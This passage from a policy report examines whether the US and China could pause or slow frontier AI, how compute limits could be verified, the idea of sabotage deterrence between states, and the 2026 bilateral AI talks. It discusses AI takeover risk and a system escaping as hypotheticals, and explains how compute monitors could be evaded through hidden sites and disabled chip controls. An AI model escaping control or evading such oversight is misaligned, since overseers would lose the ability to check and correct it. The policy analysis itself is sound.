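On December 6, Amodei wrote on X that the American industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China. He called the chances of China joining "very low" but added that "we should try", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He thought such a pause could give researchers at least another year or two to work on safety. Betz reports that the agreement would also have to be verifiable.

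Anthropic had attached similar conditions to a pause earlier in the year. According to Fudan University's governance researchers, its proposal would require leading laboratories in several countries to stop at the same time and be able to verify that the others had stopped. Amodei's own support is new. In November he had called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". By December he still thought it nearly infeasible, but he favored attempting it.

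He considers a different future more realistic, in which democracies adopt controls, including security and export measures that hold China back, and China limits its own AI because the technology threatens the Communist Party. This would require no treaty and no trust. But it depends on a guess about how Chinese leaders see their interests, and without inspections Americans would struggle to tell whether China was restraining itself or working in secret. That matters to someone with the beliefs in the first row of the earlier worked example, because they would need to be 84 percent sure of Chinese compliance before favoring a pause.

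### Could the United States slow down alone?

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts the arrival of superintelligence, thinks the United States could slow down for a while without losing its lead, whatever China does. Its paper *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that the American lead is four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms.

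They suggest several ways to use the time. The government could order a temporary pause by making companies devote all their compute to serving customers. It could instead require, for example, that 70 percent go to customers and 25 percent to safety research that the companies must publish. Outsiders can't easily tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, but the publication rule would discourage companies from disguising one as the other, because publishing capabilities work would help their competitors. The government could also forbid companies from using any model less than nine months old for AI research, or set a maximum level of risk and let outside assessors enforce it.

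For illustration, the researchers suppose that going at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that slowing down while staying ahead of China cuts it to about 40 percent. With those figures and the values in the first row of the worked example, the United States does better to slow alone than to race unless slowing reduces its chance of winning from 80 percent to below 19. Someone who puts the chance of a takeover at full speed at 30 percent, and expects slowing to reduce it in the same proportion, to 16 percent, would accept a fall from 80 percent only to about 63. Much of the disagreement about slowing alone is therefore about how dangerous AI is, even when both sides argue about China.

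*America First*, a 2026 newsletter essay, also suggests that Chinese models might slow down if American ones did, but it calls this speculation and notes that American labs now use techniques that Chinese labs invented. Knowing how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from American work would help settle this question, but nobody has measured it.

Slowing releases is also different from slowing training. If American companies kept their best models private but went on training them at full speed, Chinese companies would have less to copy and the American lead would grow. The danger of losing control of a model inside an American laboratory would stay the same. Slowing training reduces that danger but also shrinks the lead.

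The AI Futures Project has two replies to the fear that if the United States slowed AI development, China would overtake it. First, the United States could speed up again if China came close. Second, American companies are so poorly protected against foreign spies that a race to superhuman AI might hand it to China almost at once, so time spent improving security could leave the United States with a longer lead when it matters most. Both replies assume that American officials would notice in time that China was catching up. Slowing down without an international agreement would gain at most about a year, an estimate that rests on the researchers' own judgment, while an agreement might gain decades.

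### How could anyone check an agreement?

Compute is the easiest part of AI development to check, because it takes up space and uses electricity. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and in practice a training run might use 40 percent of that. California's 2025 safety law counts a model as a frontier model if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations. Reaching that threshold would take 30,000 H100s about 96 days and draw roughly 40 megawatts, as much as a town. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s would need almost eight years to do the same training.

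Governments can already count large data centers without anyone's permission. Satellites photograph the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. Since 2025, the research group Epoch AI has used such images and building permits to estimate the capacity of the biggest sites. Few factories can make advanced chips, so governments could also track the chips from production onward. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes a simple agreement in which the United States and China would limit how many gigawatts of new data centers each could build.

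Counting chips would catch a large new site but miss small ones, and it can't show what the chips are doing. It also requires knowing where existing chips went, which the United States often doesn't. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably taken about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. If all of them were as fast as H100s and ran at one site, they could do 10^26 operations in three weeks, although the site would need about 200 megawatts of power.

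Inspectors could compare serial numbers with the declared inventory, look for extra machines and interview staff. They would miss undeclared sites unless the agreement let them visit suspicious places at short notice. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived outside one in Utah. But AI has no inspectorate, and companies that are trying to keep Chinese spies out would have to admit people whom China had approved. Anthropic's embedded evaluators are useful practice for the technical part of the job, but they can't show whether two hostile governments would accept the same inspectors.

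Monitoring chips would show what they are being used for, which counting them does not. Engineers could attach network taps, which copy the data passing between machines. Training usually makes chips exchange far more data than serving customers does, so the traffic would help distinguish the two. Monitors could then repeat a random sample of the recorded work on a computer that both sides trusted. If the results didn't match, the operator had lied about what it was running. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026), such tools could eventually prove that a data center was only running finished models, that it was running a particular approved model, or that a training run was following agreed code and data. The monitors would not need to see the model's weights.

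These tools are in small pilots. Amodo, a hardware company, is testing network taps and recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, has installed verification tools on H100 servers and let a government-funded team try to defeat them. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, which makes its results more useful than a company's own demonstration. But a rack holds dozens of chips, and the largest data centers hold hundreds of thousands.

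Monitors would also miss "dark compute", the AI Futures Project's term for machines outside the agreement. Even at declared sites, training is becoming harder to distinguish from use. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and learns from the results, which means much of the computing consists of running the model, just as when a customer uses it. The AI Futures Project therefore wants engineers to develop ways to convert data centers so they can run models but not train them.

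On-chip mechanisms would do some of the checking. One would estimate a chip's location by timing its replies to a trusted server. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometers away. Others would report which software a chip is running, or stop it from joining a large cluster without a license. Nvidia has built location software that its customers can choose to install, but stronger controls would need new chip designs and would come years later. They wouldn't cover older chips, and China could leave them out of the chips it makes. Owners with time and good equipment might also disable them.

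Beijing has reason to distrust any verification mechanism that Americans design. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had hidden functions for tracking them or shutting them down. A chip that sends data to Washington might enforce export controls, but an agreement to slow AI development would need hardware that both governments had examined.

Using several methods together would help. If four methods each had an even chance of exposing a secret program and failed independently, at least one would expose it 94 percent of the time. In practice they would often fail together, because an undiscovered site would escape the inspectors, the taps and probably the on-chip controls. Spies and defectors would remain important, as they were with the Soviet germ weapons. The other country would also have to detect the program early enough to restart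 its own work before falling far behind.

### Better methods need fewer chips

Progress in algorithms weakens every method that depends on counting compute. If the cost of training a model of a given ability falls fourfold each year, as Amodei estimated in 2025, a country obeying a limit of 10^26 operations could after two years build a model that would once have needed 16 times as many. By then, the hidden site with 1,000 chips could match the original model in about six months instead of eight years.

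Negotiators could respond by lowering the limit every year. Inspectors would then have to watch smaller and smaller clusters, until the rules covered universities and ordinary businesses. Negotiators could also try to restrict the research itself, but a new algorithm may be a few pages of text, which satellites can't detect.

A limit on compute should also slow the discovery of better algorithms, because researchers find them partly by running many experiments, and AI systems that do research need chips too. How much it would slow discovery is uncertain, so a short pause is much easier to verify than a long one, even though supporters of a pause want the time for difficult safety research.

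Another drawback of a long agreement is that chips would pile up while the two countries weren't using them for frontier training. If the agreement collapsed, both could make very rapid progress at once. To discourage this, the AI Futures Project has proposed what it calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

That name echoes an older proposal that relies more heavily on threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". A state that saw a rival trying to gain dominance through AI would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Expecting sabotage, neither side would try to gain dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the United States and China are already in roughly this position, because each could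 damage the other's data centers.

A state could escalate in stages, starting with spying and then secretly sabotaging training runs. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on power supplies or cooling systems and, as a last resort, bomb the data centers. To make the threat clearer and less deadly, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that governments explain which projects they would attack, build data centers far from cities, and let each other see enough to know that none is making a bid for dominance.

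Katzke and Futerman treat the prospect of such attacks as a danger of racing, while Hendrycks and his co-authors treat it as a reason for restraint. Their proposal doesn't depend on goodwill. Even if an attack weren't certain, the chance of losing data centers worth tens of billions of dollars might be enough to restrain a government.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak at the point when a state must decide whether to act. Everyone would recognize a nuclear attack, but a bid for dominance might consist of AI systems writing code inside a company, which already happens every day. A state might act too late if it waited for proof, but acting early might start a conflict with a nuclear power over a commercial product. For similar reasons, Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments would attack in time, or at all.

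Sabotage might also cause only a delay. Companies can keep copies of their models in many places and train at more than one site. The Stuxnet worm destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them. Repeated attacks would cause a longer delay, but they would also look increasingly like war.

Secrecy is also a problem, because the threat works best if each side can see what the other is doing. According to Harris and Harris, Chinese spies can already see a great deal inside American laboratories. If the United States secured its laboratories, as Harris and Harris recommend, Beijing would find it harder to steal a model, but also harder to confirm that it had no reason to attack. Inspections could replace the information the spies had provided, so deterrence doesn't remove the need for verification.

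Finally, the threat of sabotage is meant to deter countries from seeking domination, but misalignment can arise even if no country seeks it. Two countries could keep pace with each other, provoke no sabotage and still build AI systems that neither could control.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI, but not to slow it down. During Xi's state visit in September 2026, they set up an AI dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists these commitments as the seventh of eight results. The next exchange was due in November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the American side called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence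 Dialogue", using Trump's name for AI.

The incident channel needs very little trust, because both countries gain if one warns the other that a system has escaped. But Xinhua's text sets no deadline for reporting an incident and doesn't define one, so a government embarrassed by an accident could decide that it wasn't an incident. The text also doesn't mention limits, testing or verification.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Around the meeting, Trump publicly opposed global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent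 says* (2026).

Xinhua's list of the written results of the September visit includes nothing about military uses of AI. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work. It could mean that a person must approve each strike, or only that a commander must switch the system on. The closest written precedent is narrower and covers only nuclear weapons. After President Biden met Xi in Lima in November 2024, the White House recorded their shared view that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

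IFP recommends that Washington use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. The two governments could begin by testing verification tools on each other's data centers, without promising to slow down. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists similarly measured each other's underground nuclear tests in Nevada and Kazakhstan, and the treaty that depended on those measurements took effect two years later.
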